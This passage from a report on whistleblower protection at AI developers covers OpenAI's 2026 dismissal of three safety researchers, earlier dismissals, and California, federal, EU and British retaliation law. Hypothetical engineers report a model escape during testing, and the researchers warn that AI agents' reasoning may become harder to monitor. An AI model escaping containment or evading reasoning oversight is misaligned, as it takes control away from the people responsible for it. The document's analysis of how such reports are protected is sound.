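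| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Wang says she had asked almost a year earlier for the access to be removed. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her phone's mail app, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked the IT department again to remove the access, and did not share the contents with anyone.

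OpenAI's account is less specific. When the Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to the METR review. It told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the inquiry had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

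Parts of the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Wang says the only reason she was given was that she had accessed the executive's email, but the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with what she read, but if so, it hasn't said what. Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard, while OpenAI's public account includes other misconduct. The person who dismissed Korbak may have given an incomplete account, or OpenAI may have added reasons later. A letter handed over at the meeting would have recorded the company's reasons that day.

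### The open letter and the replies

The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on the same day as their posts. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They pointed out that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while Korbak was working on it.

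The dismissed employees made modest requests. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers go on talking to outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on such contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. This was easy for the company to say, and it didn't explain why OpenAI had dismissed the people who made them.

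The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, although the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Korbak also told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He based this on what those colleagues told him, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is.

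On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent the company 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

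These are the right questions, but members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter. The lawmakers also described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. But the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. As far as is publicly known, none of the three has sued.

OpenAI has reasons to say little. A company that publicly accuses a former employee of specific misconduct may face a defamation claim if it can't prove the accusation. California also makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting another job. Describing the information might reveal more of the secret, and a detailed account could identify a colleague who gave evidence.

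These are good reasons for a company to say nothing, and they would have justified OpenAI's initial decision not to name the three. They are weaker reasons for telling the public, without giving details, that the employees did something worse than they had admitted. The employees can't answer an accusation that hasn't been explained to them, and future employers will read it. OpenAI could have given the three a confidential written explanation and let them decide whether to publish it.

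### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not publicly identified what document, message or design detail any of the three mishandled, which rule this broke, or who received the material. It has not announced who gave The Information its story, and its statements of 1 and 9 October do not accuse the three of doing so. An inquiry into a press leak led to three dismissals for conduct that OpenAI describes in much broader terms. This can happen in good faith, because investigators who search messages for one thing often find another. An employer that wanted to find a usable offence in a critic's records would also proceed this way.

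The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. Korbak believes it did because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. But he had criticised OpenAI openly, once posting that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say it. Balesni had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. OpenAI can reasonably ask why it would have tolerated these posts if it punished dissent. The researchers could answer that the Astra story turned a general worry into a commercial problem.

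Their own account also has gaps. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, but the public can't check what the authorisation covered. Some messages no longer exist, so Korbak can't produce them. An employee can breach confidentiality rules despite having good intentions or removing the details they believe to be secret.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken rules that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced them only against people it found troublesome. To find out, someone would have to compare their treatment with that of other employees who used Signal or sent edited drafts to outside researchers, which would take records that OpenAI has and the researchers don't.

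### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Margaret Mitchell

OpenAI had previously dismissed safety staff after a leak inquiry. In April 2024 The Information reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

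Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and he said the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this. He said a company lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI and his team's loyalty, and the company searched his files.

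The leak was a brainstorming document that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had sent it about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner answered that the company had discussed similar dates in public. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

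If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his dismissal was unfair, because a company should want its employees to send security warnings to directors. His case also weakens one part of the 2026 researchers' defence, because OpenAI staff had known for two years that the company might treat an edited document sent to outside researchers as a leak. But OpenAI could have used that time to write the clear rules that the 2026 letter was still asking for.

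OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a specific reason and was embarrassed when he repeated it in public. A company could wrongly conclude from this that it should tell the next person less.

Google made a more specific accusation against Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She said publicly that Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. According to press reports, Mitchell then used automated scripts to search her work messages for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021, saying its systems had detected an account sending thousands of files to several outside accounts.

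Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, about a month later. It said its review had confirmed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Outsiders at least knew what Google accused her of doing, and an automatic rule had apparently raised the alarm, rather than a manager she had criticised. But Google described the incident to reporters before its review had finished, which made it awkward for the reviewers to reach a different conclusion.

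Mitchell may have had a good motive for collecting the files and still have broken the rules by sending them outside the company. An inquiry limited to the files would have missed why she wanted them. Google changed some of its practices after the dispute over Gebru, and announced the changes on the day it dismissed Mitchell.

### Signs of a fair inquiry

Some details in these cases attract more attention than they deserve. A company may dismiss several people at the same hour to stop them from warning one another or deleting files. Being walked out by a guard is humiliating, but many companies do this routinely when they dismiss an employee with access to secrets. An employee's history as a critic proves little by itself, since critics can leak too. The legal tests for pretext, covered in the next section, rely on stronger evidence.

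In a good inquiry, investigators start with a question about an event and can identify the information that got out before they name a person. The Astra inquiry, for example, began with a published story. The company should write down the scope at the start, and if investigators come across something unrelated, they should record how they found it and open a separate inquiry. Otherwise they can keep searching until they find something, because almost anyone who has worked for years at a fast-moving company has broken some rule about documents or messaging apps.

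The allegation should be specific enough for the employee to answer. Balesni can check "You sent this diagram to this person on 14 August, and this policy forbids it" against his authorisation, but he can't do that with "You spoke too much to third parties". The company should put the allegation to the employee before deciding, and investigators should follow up the reply. In Wang's case, that would mean looking for her earlier requests to the IT department, which would take a few minutes to find if they exist.

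Investigators should also check how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If forty researchers used Signal with outside evaluators and the company dismissed only those who had argued against its plans, it needs a convincing explanation. If it had warned staff about Signal in writing and disciplined others for using it, the dismissals would look much more ordinary. A sudden change in enforcement is suspicious, especially if it comes soon after the employee raised a concern.

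The person who decides the case should not be someone the employee has criticised. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. This was a normal disagreement between colleagues, and nobody has shown that it affected the outcome. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so its remaining staff can't tell whether anyone involved in that disagreement took part.

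The reasons should also stay the same. An employer that gives different reasons in the meeting, to the press and to the employee's lawyer may just be disorganised, but people will suspect that it is looking for a reason it can defend. It can avoid this by writing the reasons down before the meeting and giving the employee a copy.

A company that can't publish its evidence can still let an independent person check it. It could hire a retired judge whom both sides accept. The judge could read the file, question the investigators and the dismissed employees, and tell staff whether the evidence supports the stated reasons for dismissal. This wouldn't require making trade secrets public. OpenAI could still do this for Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

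## Legal protection against retaliation

If a developer won't let an independent person check its reasons for a dismissal, the employee can ask a court to do it. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee for an act the law protects. American employers can normally dismiss staff at will, so a dismissed employee has to show retaliation, not just harsh treatment.

The employee has to prove that they did something protected, that the employer knew about it, and that it contributed to the harm they suffered. Courts also ask whether the employer would have done the same thing anyway, and in California the employer has to prove that it would have.

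### Which reports California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), protects employees who disclose information to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a breach.

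A report can qualify for protection even if the employer already knew about the problem. The California Supreme Court decided this in 2023, in the case of a nightclub bartender who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Whistleblower Statute Protects Employees* (2023). An engineer who reports an escaped model can therefore be protected even if colleagues have already reported it.

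Dana told the safety team, which has authority to investigate. It is less clear that she reported a breach of law, because her ticket only described a fault. She could have fixed this by mentioning the company's published promise to isolate its tests, which SB 53 requires it to keep, but few engineers would think to do that.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says the most important gap in section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect employees who report dangerous conduct that is legal. For example, if a developer released a model despite internal tests showing that it could help someone make a biological weapon, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government unless the release broke a law.

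SB 53 partly fills the gap. Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. This rule applies to frontier developers of any size, unlike the duty to run a reporting channel. But it uses the same narrow definitions as that duty, so it covers only staff who deal with the risk of safety incidents, and only dangers to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The definition of catastrophic risk in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the rule would not protect an employee alarmed by a lawful military use of a model.

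Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* shows that a large developer's reporting channel must accept a report made in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who had reasonable cause for their concern. An employee who reports a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore receive monthly updates on the report and still have no protection under this section.

Neither section covers disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October would have a weak claim if they relied on what they told outsiders. They would need to rely on what they told managers or directors, and show that it concerned a breach of law or a danger that SB 53 covers.

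### What the employer knew

To retaliate for a report, a company must know or suspect that someone made it. Section 1102.5 covers mistaken suspicion too, because it forbids employers to punish employees they believe have disclosed something or may do so. If executives wrongly suspect Owen of calling the attorney general and dismiss him for it, he may have a claim.

The person who signs an employee's dismissal letter may not know that the employee reported anything. Wallen Lawson looked after the paint maker PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice through PPG's anonymous ethics hotline and told Moore he refused to do it.

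PPG eventually told Moore to stop the practice but left him in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Some months later Moore and his supervisor recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG fired him. Courts can hold a company responsible for the motives of a manager who influenced a dismissal, even if the person who made the final decision didn't know about them. PPG could have avoided much of this problem by having someone else evaluate Lawson.

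### Proving the link, and the employer's defence

A federal judge dismissed Lawson's claim because Lawson couldn't show that poor performance was a pretext. The judge used a test, taken from a 1973 discrimination case, for finding the one true reason behind a decision.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that this was the wrong test for whistleblowers. Under section 1102.6, employees only have to show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The court quoted a definition that includes anything that tends to affect the decision "in any way", so an employee with performance problems can still meet this standard. The employer then escapes liability only if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons separate from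 the report. This is a much higher standard than the employee's. SB 53 uses the same two steps. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

An employer can defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action without the employee's report. This is hard to prove, but an employer that proves it wins the whole case. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, the jury found that a deputy sheriff's protected report had been a factor in the sheriff's department's actions against him, but that the department would have done the same anyway, so it awarded him nothing. The trial judge still ordered the county to pay $400,000 of his legal fees and about $52,000 in costs, but the appeals court reversed both orders. In *Ververka* (2024), where the employer had also proved this defence, another panel refused even to declare that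 the employer had broken the law.

An employee can prove that retaliation played a part and still receive no remedy and have legal fees to pay. This makes it especially important to compare the employee's treatment with that of colleagues who broke the same rule.

### Witnesses, and people whose job is finding problems

Owen never reported anything and only answered questions. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives information to a public body conducting an investigation, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of law. If Owen tells a state investigator that managers ignored alerts they were legally required to act on, the company may not punish him for it.

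An engineer has less protection when he answers the company's own lawyers. An in-house lawyer may count as a colleague with authority to investigate, but outside counsel isn't a colleague, and an account of eleven false alarms doesn't reveal a breach of law. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009) that an employee who described sexual harassment when internal investigators asked about it had the same protection as one who came forward unprompted. That ruling concerned federal discrimination law, so engineers can't rely on it when they talk about a test environment.

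These laws don't protect a witness from discipline for misconduct he admits. If Owen tells the state that he wrote "checked" without checking, the company may discipline him for the false entry but not for talking to the investigator. Section 1102.5 also lets an employer act against an employee who breaches attorney-client privilege, so Owen should describe what happened on Sunday night and leave out what the company's lawyers asked him.

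An employer may argue that safety researchers who report problems aren't blowing the whistle, because finding problems is their job. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, calls such reports "duty speech" and notes that American states don't protect them consistently. California's section 1102.5 protects them, since it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53 covers only people whose jobs include safety duties.

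Safety researchers may still have trouble proving that a warning led to retaliation. If a researcher loses their job after their forty-first warning in a year, the company will point to the forty it tolerated. The researcher would need to show how the last one was different, perhaps because it threatened a launch date or went to a regulator.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. The timing would help her in court, but the alleged misconduct, if OpenAI could prove it, is the kind of independent reason that section 1102.6 allows.

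### A dismissal after 60 days, or after 106

Since 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has included a presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if the employer acts against them within 90 days of a protected act. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. If Dana made her report on 1 August, the 90 days would end on 30 October, so the presumption would apply to a dismissal on 30 September but not to one on 15 November.

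She also needs to check whether the presumption covers her kind of report. Section 98.6 applies to conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, which includes section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are in a separate Chapter 5.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) shows, and section 98.6 doesn't mention that chapter.

| What Dana reported on 1 August | Dismissed on 30 September | Dismissed on 15 November |
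|---|---|---|
| The company broke its published safety framework, and so SB 53 | Presumption applies, through section 1102.5 | No presumption |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Arguable | No presumption |

The argument for extending the presumption to a report that alleges only danger rests on another part of section 98.6, which protects the exercise of "any rights afforded" to employees. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill that created the presumption, interprets this phrase as covering any right under the Labor Code, and SB 53's rights are in that code. But when legislators wrote SB 53 two years later, they gave it its own rules of proof and left out a 90-day presumption, which suggests that they may not have intended one. Dana would be much safer if her report mentioned both the danger and the breach of the framework.

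Suppose Dana did that, and the company dismisses her on 30 September for changing the network setting without the required approval. According to the committee, she only has to show that the company knew about her report and acted against her within the 90 days. The company can then answer with a legitimate reason. The committee gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after making a complaint, whom the employer can still dismiss. Dana then has to show that the company's reason is a pretext.

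Dana has a stronger position if she also sues under section 1102.5, because section 1102.6 makes the company prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. Section 1102.5 has no 90-day presumption, although the committee assumed it did. Dana would have to persuade the court to apply the presumption from section 98.6, or prove without it that her protected activity contributed to the company's action against her.

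The company will probably win if it can show that it dismissed two other engineers for skipping the same approval, and will probably lose if half her team skipped approvals and nobody else lost their job. A pay rise in early September would also help the company. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption partly because timing proves less when something good happened to the employee in between.

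The company learned about the network setting because Dana reported the escape and then helped colleagues go through the logs. If she had kept quiet, it might never have found out, so she could argue that its reason for dismissing her isn't independent of her report. The company would answer that it would have found the change in the logs sooner or later.

A federal appeals court considered a similar argument in *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016). While investigating an injury that a track foreman had reported, the railway discovered that he had taken used railway ties. The court rejected the idea that his report had contributed to his dismissal merely because it set off the investigation. The case concerned a railway safety statute and doesn't bind California's courts, but the company's lawyers would cite it. The argument is fair when the employee stole something. It is much less fair to Dana,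 because using her own account against her would teach colleagues not to report escapes they had any part in causing.

If Dana is dismissed on 15 November, she has no presumption and must use other evidence, such as a manager's emails or a sudden change in her performance reviews, to prove that her protected act contributed to the dismissal. But an earlier act by the company may fall within the 90 days. If it removed her from her team on 20 October, that was day 80. A new protected act would also start a new 90 days, so if she gave evidence to a state investigator on 1 October, the dismissal came 45 days later, within the new period.

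The 90 days start on the day of the report, even if the company only learns later who made it. If Dana reports anonymously and the company works out in November that it was her, she has already lost the presumption.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, may be the first test of these rules at a leading AI developer. Kim, who now leads an AI safety nonprofit, sued in a California state court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety.

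Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that he repeatedly warned that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions to set up safety processes and told him "AI will kill us all anyway". He also alleges that Ba tried to avoid an audit required by the EU by misrepresenting a coding model's metrics, until Musk intervened. Ba allegedly dismissed Kim by telling him they should go their separate ways.

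All of this is one side's account. When Financial Express reported the suit, neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented, and no court had ruled on the claims.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, too late for Kim, so he has to rely mainly on section 1102.5 and show that he reported what he reasonably believed was a breach of law. A warning that a chatbot will probably discriminate against people comes closer to meeting that test than a general complaint about a lax safety culture. Section 1102.5 lists state, federal and local law but not foreign law, so for the European allegation Kim would need to show that the alleged misrepresentation also broke an American law.

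The second question should be easier for Kim. He says he complained to Ba, the person who dismissed him. The cancelled presentation may also help, since the section covers employees who the employer believes may disclose something. If Kim made a protected complaint after mid-June 2025, the 90-day presumption could also apply.

Kim's lawyers will probably want evidence from Ba, who left xAI in February 2026 and returned to academia. xAI can no longer order Ba to cooperate. If the company has an independent reason for dismissing Kim, it will have to prove that reason with evidence from the time, which may be difficult if the conversation in Ba's office was as short as Kim describes.

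### Arbitration and what an employee can win

Many American employers require new staff to agree to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury in disputes. California tried to ban this requirement, but the Ninth Circuit struck down the ban in 2023 because it conflicted with federal law. Employers can therefore usually make employees who signed such an agreement arbitrate a claim under section 1102.5. xAI could try to move Kim's case to arbitration if he signed one.

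Arbitration is often faster than a trial, and California requires the employer to pay most of the cost. But hearings are generally private and appeals are very limited, so colleagues may never learn whether the company retaliated. An employee can still complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who isn't bound by the arbitration agreement because the state didn't sign it.

The senator who wrote the 90-day presumption said that the state had dismissed just over 90% of the retaliation claims in its latest report, largely because employees couldn't get evidence of their employers' motives. Those dismissals came before the presumption existed, and some of the claims were no doubt weak.

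An employee who wins in California can get damages and legal fees, and the court may order the employer to pay them a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Section 98.6 adds reinstatement and lost wages. California's courts also allow a separate claim for a dismissal that violates public policy, which can bring punitive damages, and Kim is asking for those too.

These remedies are hard to apply to pay at AI developers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts have often treated the value of unvested shares as speculative, especially in private companies. An award based on salary alone might replace only about half of an engineer's lost pay.

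SB 53 offers a covered employee more immediate relief. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe that it retaliated, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an engineer on a work visa with 60 days to find a new employer, getting the job back in the sixth week could be worth more than damages three years later. The developer may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

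### What federal law covers

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud on shareholders and some related offences to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. It also protects those who help with an investigation. The Act could protect an engineer at Google or Meta who reported that the company had lied to investors about the safety of its tests. It probably doesn't protect Kim, because xAI was privately held when he lost his job.

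The Act gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The department's early decisions also discouraged people. According to Gitau and colleagues, it dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to those subsidiaries in 2010.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets whistleblowers who face retaliation sue directly in federal court for double back pay, and it covers private companies too. But the Act defines a whistleblower as a person who gives information to the SEC, which limits whom it protects. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he contacted the SEC. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that he wasn't a whistleblower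 under the Act. He had also missed the deadline for a complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Most whistleblowers go to their employer first, but Dodd-Frank protects them from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC before the company retaliated. An AI employee who suspects that the company is misleading investors therefore has a reason to go to the SEC first, and can report internally on the same day.

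### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal statute written for AI employees. It would protect reports of federal violations connected to AI and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors. Employees would have to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use an earlier agreement to force them into arbitration.

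In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of reaching a vote. Both texts were still proposals on 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. An employee deciding in December 2026 whether to speak up should plan around existing law unless the final defence act includes the amendment.

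Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but found several gaps. Its protection for reports of danger depends on the company's "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase that no other federal whistleblower law uses. An employer could argue that even a weak response leaves the employee unprotected. For reports of lawbreaking, the bill covers only breaches of federal law, so Dana's best argument, that her company broke the framework it must follow under California's SB 53, wouldn't count. She would have to show a substantial danger instead.

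The bill as introduced also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. A METR researcher works for METR, not for the developer, so one who found that a developer had hidden test results would probably have no claim if the developer retaliated.

New York's labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and Illinois has a similar rule. An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore have broader protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

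### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Once an employee proves that they made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, with no 90-day limit, and the employer must show that it acted for justified reasons. The Directive also protects contractors, job applicants, and colleagues who help someone report.

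Of these laws, only the Directive and Britain's protect any reports to the public. Under the Directive, employees may go to the press if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with model developers can stay anonymous while they report suspected breaches of the Act, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions. The tool opened more than eight months before the protection in Article 87 applied.

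A Californian engineer can also send a report to the AI Office but will probably get little protection under EU or Californian law. The Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect reports of breaches of European law alone. An engineer in Dublin is in a stronger position, although it is unclear whether the AI Act covers an escape during testing. The Directive still protects an employee who had reasonable grounds to think the Act covered it.

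British law protects workers even without a breach, provided they reasonably believe that a disclosure to their employer is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is or is likely to be in danger. Dana would not need to mention a safety framework or show that 50 people were at risk. She could also sue without having worked for a qualifying period, and there is no cap on compensation.

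The British test for dismissal is harder to meet than California's in one respect, because the disclosure has to be the only or main reason, not just a contributing factor. If a tribunal thought the network setting was the main reason, Dana would lose this claim even if her report had also annoyed her manager. In *Royal Mail Group v. Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court made it harder for managers to hide the real reason. A manager had invented performance problems after an employee made a disclosure, and the person who dismissed her believed them. The court still treated the disclosure as the reason for the dismissal.

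A British employee can also ask a tribunal for an order that keeps their contract and pay going until the case is decided, but must apply within seven days of the dismissal. The company's written reasons for the dismissal may take 14 days, so an employee who waits for them could miss this deadline.

### Could broad protection excuse careless handling of secrets?

Developers worry that an employee who mishandles confidential information could later claim to be a whistleblower. LawAI takes this concern seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a rival could obtain a company's methods by hiring its staff.

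Existing laws already address most of the risk that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets to competitors. They protect reports to particular people, such as a manager or an attorney general, who are unlikely to use the information to compete with the developer. California's Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against employees who disclose trade secrets. This exception may be too broad, since a developer could call nearly any detail of a model's training a trade secret. Federal law gives employees immunity from trade secret liability for confidential reports to the government, but only when they report suspected breaches of law.

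An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is only partly protected. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, and it has no exception for trade secrets. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets wouldn't apply, so the developer might still sue over any secrets in the report. An employee in this position would do better to describe the danger in general terms first and let the attorney general's office ask for the technical details.

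The objection is also right that someone who expects to be dismissed could rush to make a report. Suppose an engineer learns on Monday that security staff are examining his file transfers, and on Tuesday reports a safety violation he has known about for a year. He would get the presumption if the company dismissed him that month. A dated record showing that the company opened the leak inquiry before Tuesday would do much to rebut it. A company without such a record may struggle, but companies can avoid this problem by keeping proper files.

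Public disclosure is harder to protect, and supporters of stronger laws disagree about it. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues recommended that Congress protect employees who go public after other channels fail or when danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that analysis, advised against such protection in their guide the same month because no American law had provided it before. The trade-secret objection is strongest here, since nobody can take back a published description of how to make a model more dangerous. A law could reduce the risk by protecting employees who announce that a danger exists and that the company ignored it, but not those who publish the technical details.
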